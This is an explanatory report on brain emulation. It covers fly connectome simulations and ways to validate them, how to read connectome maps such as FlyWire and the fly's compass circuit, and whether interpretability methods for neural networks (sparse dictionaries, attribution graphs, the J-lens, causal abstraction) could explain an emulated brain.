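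Engineers use this method on purpose and call it reservoir computing. They leave a network's connections fixed, often at random values, and train only the part that reads the network's activity.

Interfering with the wirings reveals the difference between them. Suppose a researcher silences neuron 1 without changing the weights. The force becomes 13% weaker and peaks at 90° with wiring A, but becomes 73% stronger and peaks at 30° with wiring B. At most one of these predictions can match what happens when the researcher silences the corresponding neuron in a living fly.

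### Flies that play Doom

In September 2026, independent programmers connected simulations of a male fly's central nervous system to video games and a robot. They used a connectome of the entire system, about 166,000 neurons, that Janelia, Google and their partners had published days earlier. Because the connectome includes the nerve cord, a model could in principle move a body through the fly's own motor circuits.

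Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most lack a complete loop from sensation to movement. The fly that played Beat Saber, a game of slicing blocks in time to music, made little use of what it saw. Its creator said he had overtrained it on one song and that it couldn't play others. Mineault thinks the connectome is "beside the point" in other projects, where programmers trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome or ran the training through the connectome itself.

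Business Standard's *From dancing to playing poker* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes a fly that parallel parked a car after hundreds of failed attempts and another that danced to "YMCA" in response to four tones. Mark Unthank, who made the parking fly, said the general aim was to find the dumbest thing a fly could do. These projects show how many tasks people can attach to the same wiring, though it would be unfair to judge them as failed neuroscience.

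The most interesting of them played the shooting game Doom, though it played badly. Its creator, Alex Wormuth, turned each frame of the game into signals for 3,335 of the fly's brightness-sensing neurons and 811 colour-sensing ones, according to Infobae's *Google creó el mapa del cerebro de una mosca* (2026). Software then translated the network's activity into turning, moving and shooting. When the character took damage, the program stimulated two dopamine neurons. PlayGround.ru's *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM* adds that this stimulation changed the strength of almost 4,200 connections onto MBON11, a neuron in the brain region where flies form learned associations.

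After thousands of rounds, the fly still couldn't survive. An earlier version had failed tests of simple conditioning, and Wormuth told the Times that although the fly had killed an enemy, he didn't think it had learned that it needed to.

The failure at Doom is in some ways more informative than the success at Beat Saber, because Wormuth tried to use the fly's own learning circuit. But it isn't evidence against the connectome, since a living fly presumably couldn't play Doom either. An accurate copy of a fly should be bad at the things flies are bad at. The Carboncopies Foundation says an emulation must match the original, however well or badly the original performs.

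### Tests that could tell them apart

One useful test is to record a real brain, fit the model to part of the recordings and see whether it predicts the rest. The sphinx would fail because none of its neurons corresponds to any neuron in a fly. A more specific test for Eon's fly could use the ring of neurons that, as Mineault explains, works as a fly's internal compass. Activity moves around this ring as a real fly turns, so turning the virtual fly should move the activity in its ring in the same way.

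The Carboncopies Foundation proposes the compass as a test, but thinks it is even more important for the model to match a real fly's brain activity when the fly isn't performing a task. Eon's brain model would do poorly on this second test because it has no resting activity to compare.

A second test is to silence or stimulate particular cells in the model and compare the effects with those in living animals. This is needed because a model can predict activity without including the neurons' effects on one another, as Wang and colleagues' network did. Shiu and colleagues ran this test for feeding and grooming, so their brain model deserves more confidence than the video that made it famous.

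Zanichelli and colleagues want the field to adopt tests of this kind, along with tests of behaviour in a body. They say the field has no standard way to evaluate emulations. The Carboncopies Foundation is developing a Brain Emulation Challenge, partly because few people have published validated attempts to rebuild a circuit's function from a scan.

A third test replaces the model's wiring. Benjamin Cowley, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told The Transmitter that researchers should ask whether a randomly connected network could produce the same behaviour. If a random network or a worm's brain does equally well, the behaviour is no evidence that the model's wiring is right.

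The details of this comparison matter, because researchers have to retrain the output network for every wiring they try. Suppose they take the weights trained for wiring A and use them with wiring B:

0.50 cos θ + 0.87 cos(θ − 30°) ≈ 1.32 cos(θ − 19°)

The force is now 32% too strong and peaks at 19° instead of 60°, so the fly stumbles. Two new weights would fix the problem, so the stumbling doesn't show that only wiring A can produce walking. The sphinx would probably stumble too if somebody shuffled its connections after training, even though worm wiring isn't specially suited to moving legs. Researchers should also record how much training each network needs, since the right wiring might make a task easier to learn without being necessary for it.

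### The 2025 checklist

Zanichelli and colleagues also define a "minimal brain emulation", which is a list of what a model must contain before it can count as an emulation at all. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* gives five requirements. The brain models in Eon's fly and the sphinx compare with them roughly as follows:

| Requirement | Eon's fly | The sphinx, as a model of a worm |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all the neurons | 127,400 of about 140,000 | All 302 |
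| An accurate map of the synapses | Yes | Yes |
| A variety of cell types | Little beyond excitatory and inhibitory | Little beyond excitatory and inhibitory |
| Neurons modelled at least as single points | Yes | Roughly, though they don't spike |
| Timing fine enough for spikes | Yes | Hard to apply, because most worm neurons don't spike |

The first row depends on which version of the definition one uses. Eon's brain model has about 91% of the fly's neurons, which meets the full report's 90% threshold for a whole brain but not the summary site's 95% threshold. Shiu co-wrote the report and owns shares in Eon, as the site discloses, though the requirements don't seem to favour the company much.

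On this list, the sphinx does nearly as well as Eon's fly. The requirements describe the parts of a brain model, so they don't show when somebody has attached a worm's brain to the wrong body. Zanichelli and colleagues treat accuracy as a separate matter and have further scales for a model's outputs. These cover how complex its behaviour is, whether it copes with unfamiliar situations, how much of an individual's personality it reproduces, and whether it can learn over seconds, days or years. The team also scored existing simulations from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions, and none scored highly on all of them.

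Plasticity isn't among the five requirements, so a model that never learns could qualify as a minimal emulation. An upload would need plasticity, though, and learning is another good test. Researchers could expose a virtual fly to two smells and stimulate its punishment neurons whenever one of them is present. The fly should learn to avoid that smell, but not if the same stimulation arrives at random times. It should also learn and forget about as fast as a real fly.

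Even an emulated fly that passed all these tests might only be a good copy of flies in general. The Carboncopies Foundation asks whether an upload has "the specific memories or synaptic weights of an individual", and calls a model without them generic. Researchers could test this by training ten flies to avoid one of two smells, choosing the smell for each fly by coin toss. They would then scan the flies' brains and give the scans to builders, who would emulate each fly without knowing which smell it had been trained to avoid. If the builders were only guessing, the chance that all ten emulations would avoid the right smell would be 1 in 1,024. Shiu and colleagues' method would probably fail this test, because it sets a connection's strength by the number of synapses, and a fly may be able to learn about a smell without changing that number.

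## What maps of brain circuits let a person read

A copy could pass tests like these without anyone understanding how it works. To understand it, somebody would have to read its files, much as neuroscientists now read the wiring of a fruit fly's brain, which is the closest existing equivalent. They have turned microscope images of fly brains into maps that a biologist can search by name.

### From images to named parts

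*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) describes FlyWire, a map of one female fly's brain. Software traced each cell through thousands of thin slices, and people corrected its mistakes. Other software found the synapses and matched them to the cells on either side. The map has 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses between them. The whole brain contains about 130 million synapses, so more than half don't yet have an identified neuron on both sides. Two cells may therefore be connected even if the map shows no connection between them.

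The map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord used in the Doom demonstration appeared in *Cell* in September 2026. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025) had first described it in a preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male central nervous system*. The map has 166,691 neurons, but the number of connections depends on how they are counted. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, give 125 million, which is about the number of synapses with an identified neuron on each side. Berg and colleagues give 25.6 million because they count all the synapses from one neuron to another as a single connection.

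Correcting the male map took about 44 years of human work. At that rate, correcting a map of a brain with 86 billion neurons would take about 23 million years of work, though the software keeps improving.

A list of 166,691 neurons is still too long for a person to take in, so researchers group the cells into types. An earlier map, which covered about half of a female brain, sorted its neurons by shape into 5,235 types. Schlegel, Yin and colleagues looked for those types in FlyWire and couldn't reliably find 32% of them (*Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*, 2024). They therefore proposed a stricter definition, under which cells form a type if each one is more similar to cells in a different brain than to any other cell in its own. This prevents researchers from defining a type by features that arose by chance as one fly grew.

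FlyWire has 8,453 neuron types and the male map has 11,691. The classification seems to be becoming more stable. Berg and colleagues revised the types of only about 4% of FlyWire's neurons, whereas over 44% of the half-brain map's types changed in the earlier comparison.

In Codex, FlyWire's main browser, a user can search for neurons by label, view their shapes and look up their connections. The broadest label, flow, shows whether a neuron carries signals into the brain, out of it or within it. Below flow are nine "superclasses", such as sensory and motor neurons, then classes, then types. Schlegel and colleagues call the labels a "human-readable parts list". People can view the male map in Neuroglancer, a browser that Google built for very large images.

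A third map, published in *Nature* in June 2026, covers a female fly's brain and nerve cord together. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* gives this example of a labelled neuron:

| Label | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type | LB1a |
| Kind of cell | Sensory neuron, for taste |
| Body part | Labellum, the tip of the proboscis |
| Side | Right |
| Function | Detects bitter substances |
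| Predicted transmitter | Acetylcholine |

These rows are much easier to understand than a line that gives only two neuron numbers and a strength, but they rest on different kinds of evidence. The images show where the cell is. Software predicted the transmitter from the appearance of the cell's synapses. The label "bitter" depends on earlier experiments with living flies, because nobody could see it in an image.

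Most cells don't have such helpful labels. A name like AVLP534 gives only a brain region and a number, so a reader who finds the cell in Codex still has to work out what it does.

### The fly's compass

The fly's compass, the ring of neurons mentioned earlier, is probably the best example of a circuit that people have learned to read. At any moment one part of the ring is more active than the rest, and this spot of activity moves around the ring as the fly turns. It does so even in the dark, although less accurately.

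In the 1990s, long before anybody mapped this circuit, theorists designed similar ones to explain neurons in rats that fire when the animal faces a particular direction. In their models, each cell in a ring excites its neighbours and inhibits cells further away, so only one spot of activity can persist. Two extra sets of cells move the spot round the ring, one when the animal turns right and the other when it turns left.

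A reader can work through a simplified version by hand. It has eight positions on a ring, 45° apart. At each step, the position with the most input becomes active and the others become inactive. The active position gives itself 2 units of input. During a right turn, the right-turn cells also carry 3 units from the active position to the next position around the ring. During a left turn, the left-turn cells do the same in the other direction.

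| Step | What happens | Inputs | Active position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No turn | Position 1 gets 2 | 1 |
| 2 | Right turn | Position 1 gets 2, position 2 gets 3 | 2 |
| 3 | Right turn | Position 2 gets 2, position 3 gets 3 | 3 |
| 4 | No turn | Position 3 gets 2 | 3 |
| 5 | Light adds 5 units to position 7 | Position 3 gets 2, position 7 gets 5 | 7 |
| 6 | No turn, light off | Position 7 gets 2 | 7 |

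Two steps of turning move the spot by 90°, and the ring keeps the new heading after the turn ends. Step 5 is an experiment. If the theory is right, a strong enough artificial spot should replace the natural one and stay after the light goes off.

In 2017 researchers used light to create a second spot of activity in the compass circuit of living flies, and the original spot disappeared. The circuit then maintained the artificial spot much as it would a natural one. Another team stimulated the cells that move the spot around, and it shifted as the theory predicted. When they blocked those cells, the spot no longer followed the fly's turns properly in the dark.

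A few years later, the map of half a brain showed the circuit's complete wiring. Researchers found the kinds of connection the theory requires, along with many others that weren't part of it.

The description "the active spot follows the fly's heading" is therefore readable, and when combined with the ring mechanism, it is faithful over a wide range of conditions. It correctly predicts what happens when somebody adds activity or blocks cells, whereas the description "it remembers the last input" failed to do so for the two-unit memory.

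The wiring alone couldn't have established this. Suppose the right-turn cells in the simplified ring carried 1 unit instead of 3. The next position would never get more input than the active one, so the spot would never move, yet a diagram of the connections would look the same. Researchers knew that the real spot moves because they had watched it.

Even someone who understood the circuit perfectly also couldn't tell from the wiring diagram alone which way a particular fly had been facing. The compass has no fixed north, so the same place on the ring can correspond to different directions in different flies. Each fly learns which landmarks go with which part of the ring, partly through changes to synapses from visual neurons.

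### From the senses to the muscles

Researchers needed decades of theory and experiment to understand the compass, which uses a small fraction of the fly's neurons. The brain-and-cord project tried to draw conclusions about the whole nervous system at once. Its map traces signals from the sense organs through the brain and cord to the neurons that control muscles, glands and internal organs.

The team needed a quick way to estimate how much any neuron affects any other, so they devised a score called influence. To calculate it, a computer feeds a steady signal into one neuron and works out how much reaches each of the others. The strength of a connection from A to B is

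(synapses from A to B) ÷ (all synapses onto B)

Suppose neuron A makes 20 of the 100 synapses onto B, and B makes 20 of the 100 synapses onto C. The signal that reaches C by this route is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of the original. An equally strong route through another neuron, D, would bring the total to 0.08. The team then took the logarithm of each total and added a constant so that no score would be negative. They calculated about 24 billion scores.

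The calculation ignores whether a connection excites or inhibits. If B excites C and D inhibits it, the two routes might cancel out in a living fly, leaving A with no effect on C, but the total would still be 0.08. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* warns that the scores don't demonstrate functional connections and are "no substitute for experiments".

By this measure, the neurons that control a body part usually get their strongest influence from sensors in the same part. Sensors in the pharynx, for example, have the most influence on the neurons that move it. Swallowing changes what these sensors detect, which completes a loop. Weaker, longer routes connect these loops. Sensors in the crop, where a fly stores food, also influence the pharynx, and the team suggests that they might limit feeding when the crop is filling too fast.

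Many of the longer routes pass through the neck, where 1,316 neurons carry signals down from the brain and 1,849 carry them up. The team sorted these neurons into clusters by their direct connections. They then guessed what each cluster does, using the influence scores and the 9.3% of neck neurons whose functions were already known.

One cluster got the name "threat response". It is a useful name, but it mixes several kinds of claim:

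| Claim about the cluster | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Its cells have similar direct connections | The images, although only 18% of detected synapses have an identified cell on both sides |
| Detectors for approaching objects influence it | A calculation from the wiring |
| Some of its cells take part in responses to threats | Earlier experiments on those cells |
| The cluster as a whole controls responses to threats | An inference from the other three |

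A user who sees only the name could easily take the inference for a measurement.

The map also shows possible inputs and outputs of the compass. The compass needs a signal for how fast the fly is turning, and the map shows a route by which commands to the wings could reach it from the nerve cord. The compass could then start updating before the turn has happened. Cells called PFL1 compare the fly's heading with its goal, and the map shows that they connect to neurons that probably steer flight. The paper describes such cells only as "positioned to" do these things. Researchers would have to interfere with them, as they did with the ring, to find out whether they do.

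The compass and the region where flies learn about smells have little influence on the muscles by this score. The team proposes that these regions supervise some actions but are not needed for most. In The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals*, team member Rachel Wilson says it is "kind of a mystery" how regions with such weak connections to the controls affect behaviour so much. Part of the answer may be that the score is based on synapse counts, and a few well-placed synapses could matter more than their number suggests.

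Berg and colleagues used a different measure, maximum flow, to trace routes from senses to muscles in the male map. Maximum flow is the most signal a set of connections could carry at once, and it also ignores whether connections excite or inhibit. They caution against reading too much into a low flow, because the calculation can reach its maximum without using every possible route.

### How short the account could be

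Suppose someone reads one connection a second, day and night. For a human brain with 10¹⁴ synapses, this would take

10¹⁴ ÷ 31.6 million seconds in a year ≈ 3.2 million years

A map of a fly's brain is more manageable. The next table gives reading times for successively shorter versions of one such map, FlyWire. The row for cell types includes only the types that researchers matched between FlyWire and the half-brain map, and it counts a connection if it appears in at least one of three half-brains.

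| Version | Entries | Reading time | What this version leaves out | A question it can still answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses between identified neurons | 54.5 million | 21 months | Unmatched synapses, and the missing parameters discussed earlier | Where do these two cells touch? |
| Connections between neurons | 15.1 million | 25 weeks | Where on each cell the synapses are | Which cells can signal directly to this one? |
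| Connections between types | 573,000 | 6.6 days | Differences between cells of the same type | Which types usually receive signals from this type? |
| Links between 78 regions | At most 6,084 | 1 hour 41 minutes | Which cells make the links | Which regions send signals to this one? |
| Links between 9 superclasses | At most 81 | 81 seconds | Where in the brain the links are | Where does most of the brain's input come from? |

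Even the shortest version is correct about what it covers. For instance, Schlegel and colleagues found that 55% of the synaptic input to the central brain comes from the visual system, and a reader can use that fact without knowing about individual cells.

But a reader can draw wrong conclusions from a short version because it leaves out details that a longer one includes. For example, if a regional map correctly shows that region A sends signals to region B and that B sends signals to region C, a reader may wrongly conclude that a signal can get from A to C. The cells in B that receive signals from A may have no connection, even an indirect one, to the cells that send signals to C. A reader can make the same mistake with a map of cell types whenever a type contains more than one cell.

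Grouping neurons by type also lets a reader learn about flies in general, not just one fly. Schlegel and colleagues found that if two types are connected by more than ten synapses in one half-brain, the connection reappears in each of the others more than 90% of the time. These connections make up 16% of the total but contain about 79% of the synapses, so someone studying how flies work can reasonably start with them and ignore the rest at first.

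People reading an upload couldn't ignore the rest so easily. DNp42, a neuron that carries commands down from the brain, makes a fly walk backwards away from something unpleasant. On the right side of the FlyWire brain, it receives 34 synapses from a cell type called PLP146, but it receives none on the left or in the half-brain map. This difference may be an accident of growth, and nobody has shown that it changed how that fly behaved. The connection still belongs in a description of this particular fly, though probably not in one of a typical fly.

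### Where repetition shortens the map

A brain map becomes much shorter wherever the same arrangement repeats. The clearest example is the fly's eye, which has hundreds of facets, each facing a slightly different direction. Behind each facet is a column of neurons much like the others. Mineault compares this wiring to a convolutional neural network, which applies the same small set of weights at every point in a picture.

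If the columns were identical, the number of synapses from a type A cell at position p to a type B cell at position q would depend only on the two types and the distance and direction between the cells:

synapses = K_AB(q − p)

If each A cell in a row of 700 columns connects to the B cell in its own column and to the B cells on either side, a full list has 700 + 699 + 699 = 2,098 connections. A shorter description has three numbers and an instruction to repeat them along the row. With two dimensions and dozens of cell types, the reduction is much larger. Lappalainen and colleagues used this repetition to keep the number of unknowns in their visual model small.

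Elsewhere in the fly's brain, grouping neurons into types shortens the list less. FlyWire averages about 16 neurons per type, but more than half of the neurons are in the eyes' processing regions, so the average is misleading for the rest of the brain. Among the types that Schlegel and colleagues matched across brains, 59% had just one cell in each half of the brain. Giving such a cell a type lets a person find it in other flies, but within one half of a brain, the list of these types is as long as the list of their cells.

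In one part of the fly's brain, cells of the same type also have different connections. Kenyon cells, which flies need to store memories of smells, receive signals as a group from about 130 neurons that carry information about odours. Each Kenyon cell connects to a largely random selection of the 130, although researchers have found some patterns. The number of Kenyon cells also varies, with about 2,600 on each side of the FlyWire brain and 1,917 in the half-brain map.

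The short description "Kenyon cells receive largely random inputs" helps explain how a fly can tell many smells apart, because different smells will activate different sets of cells. But it can't be used to predict which smells activate a particular cell. If each cell receives 6 of the 130 possible inputs, there are about 6 billion possible combinations, so specifying one cell's inputs requires about 33 bits. If the inputs really are random, no summary can reduce this, because one cell's inputs can't be used to predict another's.

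Much of the human cortex may be more like this than like the fly's eye. Its cells also fall into types, and a map could accurately state that, in nearly everyone, cells of one type connect to a tenth of the nearby cells of another type. But if learning affects *which* tenth, or how strong those connections are, the statement leaves out differences in what people have learned.

Suppose learning left one yes-or-no fact in each of 10¹⁴ synapses, none of which could be predicted from the others. A complete account of these facts would need at least 10¹⁴ bits, because any shorter code would give two different brains the same description. That is 12.5 terabytes, or 12.5 million books of a megabyte each.

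This is a worst case, because the facts almost certainly aren't independent. People live in similar worlds, and cells that learned to recognise edges or vowels may follow patterns that hold across much of the cortex and from one person to another. Many synapses may also make no noticeable difference to the person's behaviour. A good account could leave those out, just as one of the compass can leave out most of what its neurons are made of. Nobody has a map of enough human cortex, with enough information about what its cells do, to measure how much shorter such an account could be.

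### Describing how the wiring came about

Some neuroscientists would rather describe how a brain gets its wiring than describe the wiring itself, an idea that comes from artificial networks. A network that recognises objects in photographs may have millions of weights, but an engineer can describe how to make one in a page or two. The description must include the architecture (how units are arranged and connected before training), the objective (such as naming the objects in as many photographs as possible), and the learning rule that adjusts the weights after each mistake.

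For a brain, the architecture would be something like the wiring that genes and early growth produce. The objective might be to predict what the senses will detect next, or to get food and avoid injury, and the learning rule would describe how synapses change. Byrnes's readable program, described earlier, would contain much the same things. If researchers could find all three, their description of them might be short, even though a full description of the finished brain would be long.

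Such an account might explain why people learn faces easily but struggle to learn long lists of numbers, or predict what would happen to a child who grew up without seeing vertical lines. A reader might never work out either of these from a complete connectome.

But the account would be the same for people who had learned very different things. Suppose the learning rule from earlier has a rate of 0.2, so that each visit to a café moves its value a fifth of the way towards the reward. Ann and Ben both start with a value of 0 for the same café. Ann has a good visit, with a reward of 1, and then a bad one, with a reward of 0. Her value rises to 0.2 and then falls to 0.16. Ben has the same two visits in the opposite order, so his value stays at 0 and then rises to 0.2. They have the same architecture, objective, learning rule and set of experiences, but Ben now likes the café slightly more. Finding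 this out requires either the stored values or the order of the visits.

An engineer who had a network's architecture, objective, learning rule, starting weights and every training example in order could, in principle, repeat the training and get the same network. That description would be complete but no longer short, because it would include all the training data. The equivalent for a person would be everything that had ever reached her senses, plus the accidents of growth and the random activity that affected what she learned. Nobody has such a record, so what she learned can be found only in her brain.

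## Whether methods for explaining neural networks would explain an emulated brain

What a person had learned might be easier to find in an emulation than in living tissue. Researchers could record every simulated cell at once, change any connection, and rerun the same second as often as they liked. People already have this kind of access to artificial neural networks, but the networks are still hard to explain. Two researchers have also used this kind of access to try to explain a computer chip, where they could check their answers against the known design.

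### Neuroscience on a chip

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and Commodore 64 computers. Another team had already photographed the chip under a microscope and traced the wiring of its 3,510 transistors, which work as switches. The resulting simulation was accurate enough to run old video games. Jonas and Kording treated three of these games as behaviours of an animal, and a transistor switching on as a spike.

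Engineering students learn how such a chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then moves or combines numbers held in small stores called registers, using circuits such as adders. A successful analysis should have led towards that description, but none of these did:

| Analysis | What it found | What it missed or got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Groups that hold data, invert signals or control registers | How the groups compute anything together |
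| Disabling one transistor at a time | 1,560 that stop all three games, and 186 that stop only one | The transistors' real jobs, such as adding |
| Comparing activity with brightness on the screen | A few transistors that strongly "prefer" a certain brightness | The ones shown have no direct role in setting brightness |
| Comparing transistors with one another | Weak links between pairs, but strong coordination overall | What the coordination is for |
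| Averaging activity over regions | Rhythms much like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past helps predict another's future | Some real influences, such as from the decoder to the registers | In one game, an influence that certainly exists |
| Reducing all the activity to six signals | Signals that follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | How the chip processes information |

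The program for *Donkey Kong* sits in a separate memory, and the processor only follows its instructions, so the 186 transistors don't show that the chip has special parts for the game. Jonas and Kording counted a game as stopped if it failed to draw its first frame, so a transistor may be on the list just because one game needed a certain addition while starting up and the others didn't.

Even the engineer's description of the processor contains nothing about *Donkey Kong*, much as the simulator in the database proposal contains nothing about the person it runs.

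Jonas and Kording used mostly classic methods and recorded the chip only while the games were starting up, so better experiments might have revealed more. They say that disabling transistors would have been far more informative if they had also controlled which instructions the chip was executing. A good theory would also have helped, as it did with the fly's compass, because anyone who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one.

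The chip should also have been easier to understand than a brain, because it has one kind of transistor and no randomness, and the researchers could record and alter all of it. Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too readily from processors to brains, but their results are good evidence that complete data about a system isn't enough to understand how it works.

### Sparse dictionaries

Researchers who study language models have developed methods that make more use of complete access. Their first problem is that a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over many units.

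Suppose a network has only two units but represents three concepts. "Dog" produces the activity (1,0), "tax" produces (0,1) and "rain" produces (1,1). Each unit responds to rain and to one other concept, so labelling the units one at a time would be misleading. A better description lists the three patterns, which researchers call *features*, and expresses any activity as a combination of them.

Nobody knows the features of a real network in advance, so researchers train a second network to find them. They make this quantity as small as possible:

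(error in reproducing the activity) + λ × (cost of the active features)

The second term penalizes the use of many features at once, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The result is a *sparse dictionary*, a very long list of features of which only a few are active at a time. People then read the texts that activate a feature and give it a label such as "basketball".

This method assumes that the description with fewer active features is the right one, which can be wrong. With this dictionary, the activity (1,1) could represent either "rain" or "dog" plus "tax". The penalty on active features favours "rain", which is a mistake if the text is about a tax on dogs.

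### Attribution graphs

A dictionary lists concepts but doesn't show how a network uses them. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, draw diagrams of the steps between a prompt and the next word. A language model passes each word, or piece of a word, through a series of layers. In most layers, a process called attention brings in information from earlier words, and then a block of ordinary units transforms it. The researchers proceed as follows:

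1. They train a sparse dictionary to reproduce what the blocks of ordinary units do to their inputs.
2. They put the dictionary's features in place of those units, which gives them a *replacement model*.
3. For one particular prompt, they add corrections that make the replacement model's activity match the original's exactly. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine what information moves from one word to another.
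4. They draw an arrow from each active feature to the later features it affects. The strength of the arrow is the first feature's activity times the weight between them, so an activity of 3 and a weight of 0.5 contribute 1.5.
5. They remove the least important features and arrows, then group similar features by hand.
6. They change features in the original model to check whether the effects match the diagram.

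For the problem 36 + 59, the diagram shows several routes to the answer in one of Anthropic's models. One route estimates the total at about 92, while another uses the 6 and the 9 to find that it ends in 5, and together they give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model output 98, as though it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have produced 92, because 6 and 6 make 12, but the model output 91. The diagram correctly showed which parts of the calculation would be disrupted, but it wasn't accurate enough to predict every answer.

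Without corrections, the best replacement model for a small 18-layer model chose the same next word as the original in only about half of the test cases. The test cases were words that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easy words didn't inflate the score. The corrections appear in the diagram as errors with arrows leading out but none leading in, because the method can't trace what caused them. Ameisen and colleagues warn that even if the two models' activity matches exactly, they may work differently inside. In this report's terms, the replacement model might be only a simulation of the network.

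The diagrams also don't show why attention moves information to a particular place, because the researchers freeze the attention patterns. Removing the less important features typically makes a diagram ten times smaller while losing about 20% of the behaviour it explained. The smaller diagram, which explains one word after one prompt, may still have hundreds of features and tens of thousands of arrows.

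Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says that attribution graphs "(partially)" reveal a model's steps. Other researchers can now make their own graphs with software that *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) reports testing on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

### The J-space

A newer method looks for things a model could put into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ask how a small change to the activity in one layer would affect the words the model produces, immediately or later in the text. They calculate this effect for many positions in 1,000 texts and average the results:

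J = average of (change in final layer ÷ change in this layer)

J is a large table of numbers, because every part of one layer can affect every part of the other. The model has a fixed procedure for turning its final layer into a score for each word. Combining that procedure with J gives every word in the model's vocabulary its own pattern of activity in the earlier layer. Researchers can list the words whose patterns are strongest at any moment, using a tool they call the J-lens. The J-space is their name for the activity that a few of these patterns can describe.

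When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens shows "spider", although that word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a similar hidden step, these swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time.

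Typically about 25 of the J-space's word patterns are active at once, and together they never account for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activity. Much of the rest seems to concern grammar and other bookkeeping, so its larger share doesn't make it proportionally more important. In another test, the researchers identified the activity for a hidden concept without using the J-lens, then split it into the parts inside and outside the J-space. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the much larger outside part.

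The J-lens also misses important information. A model can break lines of text at the right width without any number appearing in the J-space, so it must track length elsewhere. The number does appear if someone asks how long the line is. The method also has trouble with concepts that take more than one word, and it doesn't show how concepts relate to each other. A reader who saw "dog", "man" and "bite" in a list could not tell who bit whom. Gurnee and colleagues say that some lists make no sense to them.

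### Testing an account by changing a part

The spider experiment is an example of a general test of whether an account is faithful. A researcher changes a part of the account, makes the corresponding change to the system, and compares the results. The theory behind this test is called *causal abstraction*.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and somebody claims that it adds the first two, stores their sum in a certain group of units, and then adds the third. A researcher can run the network on 4, 5 and 6 and save the activity of that group, which should represent 9. She then runs the network on 1, 2 and 3 but replaces the group's activity with the saved version. If the claim is right, the answer should be 9 + 3 = 12. If the network still answers 6, it isn't using those units as claimed. The share of such swaps that produce the expected answer is one measure of the explanation's faithfulness.

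The same idea can be written as

τ(N(h)) = A(τ(h))

where h is the network's activity, N is its next step, A is the matching step in the account, and τ translates activity into the account's terms. Running the network and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then following the account. This must still be true after somebody interferes with h. The equation resembles the definition of emulation near the start of the report, except that τ can discard detail. Without that freedom, the account would be as long as the network.

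The test can separate what a network represents from what it uses. In one experiment, Claude read a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens. After the researchers swapped it for "French", Claude said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote in fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared during both tasks, so the list of words alone couldn't have shown that Claude was using it for only one of them.

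### Several accounts that all pass

More than one explanation of the same network can pass these tests. This is a problem of identifiability, like the earlier question of whether measurements determine a brain's parameters. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines whether explanations are identifiable, using networks whose parameters were known exactly.

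They trained tiny networks to compute XOR, the "one or the other but not both" operation used in Rule 30. In one network with two layers of three hidden units, they searched for every part that could do the task on its own and found 85. They then tried to interpret each unit in these parts as a logical step such as AND or OR, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per part, or 45,543 in total.

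This can happen with a single unit. If it adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, its activity is 0, 1 or 2. A reader who counts anything above 0 as "on" will call it an OR unit, while one who counts only 2 as "on" will call it an AND unit. Both descriptions are correct, and the choice between them affects how the reader interprets the units that follow.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction. They started with two step-by-step methods for computing XOR and looked for places in the network that matched them. Both methods passed the swapping test perfectly, in a total of 159 places, so the test could not establish which method the network used, or where.

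As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of accounts of the first type rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, but it stopped falling at about four tasks. A brain is much bigger than these networks but also does far more things with the same cells, so it is hard to say which effect would dominate.

These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models might behave differently. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why. They found 3,209 working circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network, though its task, distinguishing handwritten 0s from 1s, was still very simple.

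They also consider the reply that having several explanations is harmless if each one lets people predict and control the network. Classical mechanics, for example, has two standard formulations that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. This reply seems right for someone who only wants to know what a network will do next, but it is less reassuring for someone who wants to edit an emulated person. If two explanations place the same step in different cells, the editor has to choose which cells to change, and those cells may also help with tasks that nobody tested.

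A stricter test might rule out some of the rival accounts. Suppose a network has two separate circuits that can each do a task alone. An account that mentions only the first circuit will pass a test in which researchers remove everything else, but it will fail if they remove only that circuit, because the second can still do the task. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an account to cover all of a network's states, or to give a causal reason for leaving something out. They don't expect simplicity to determine which account is right, because an account with one extra unit isn't necessarily wrong.

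### What would carry over to an emulated brain

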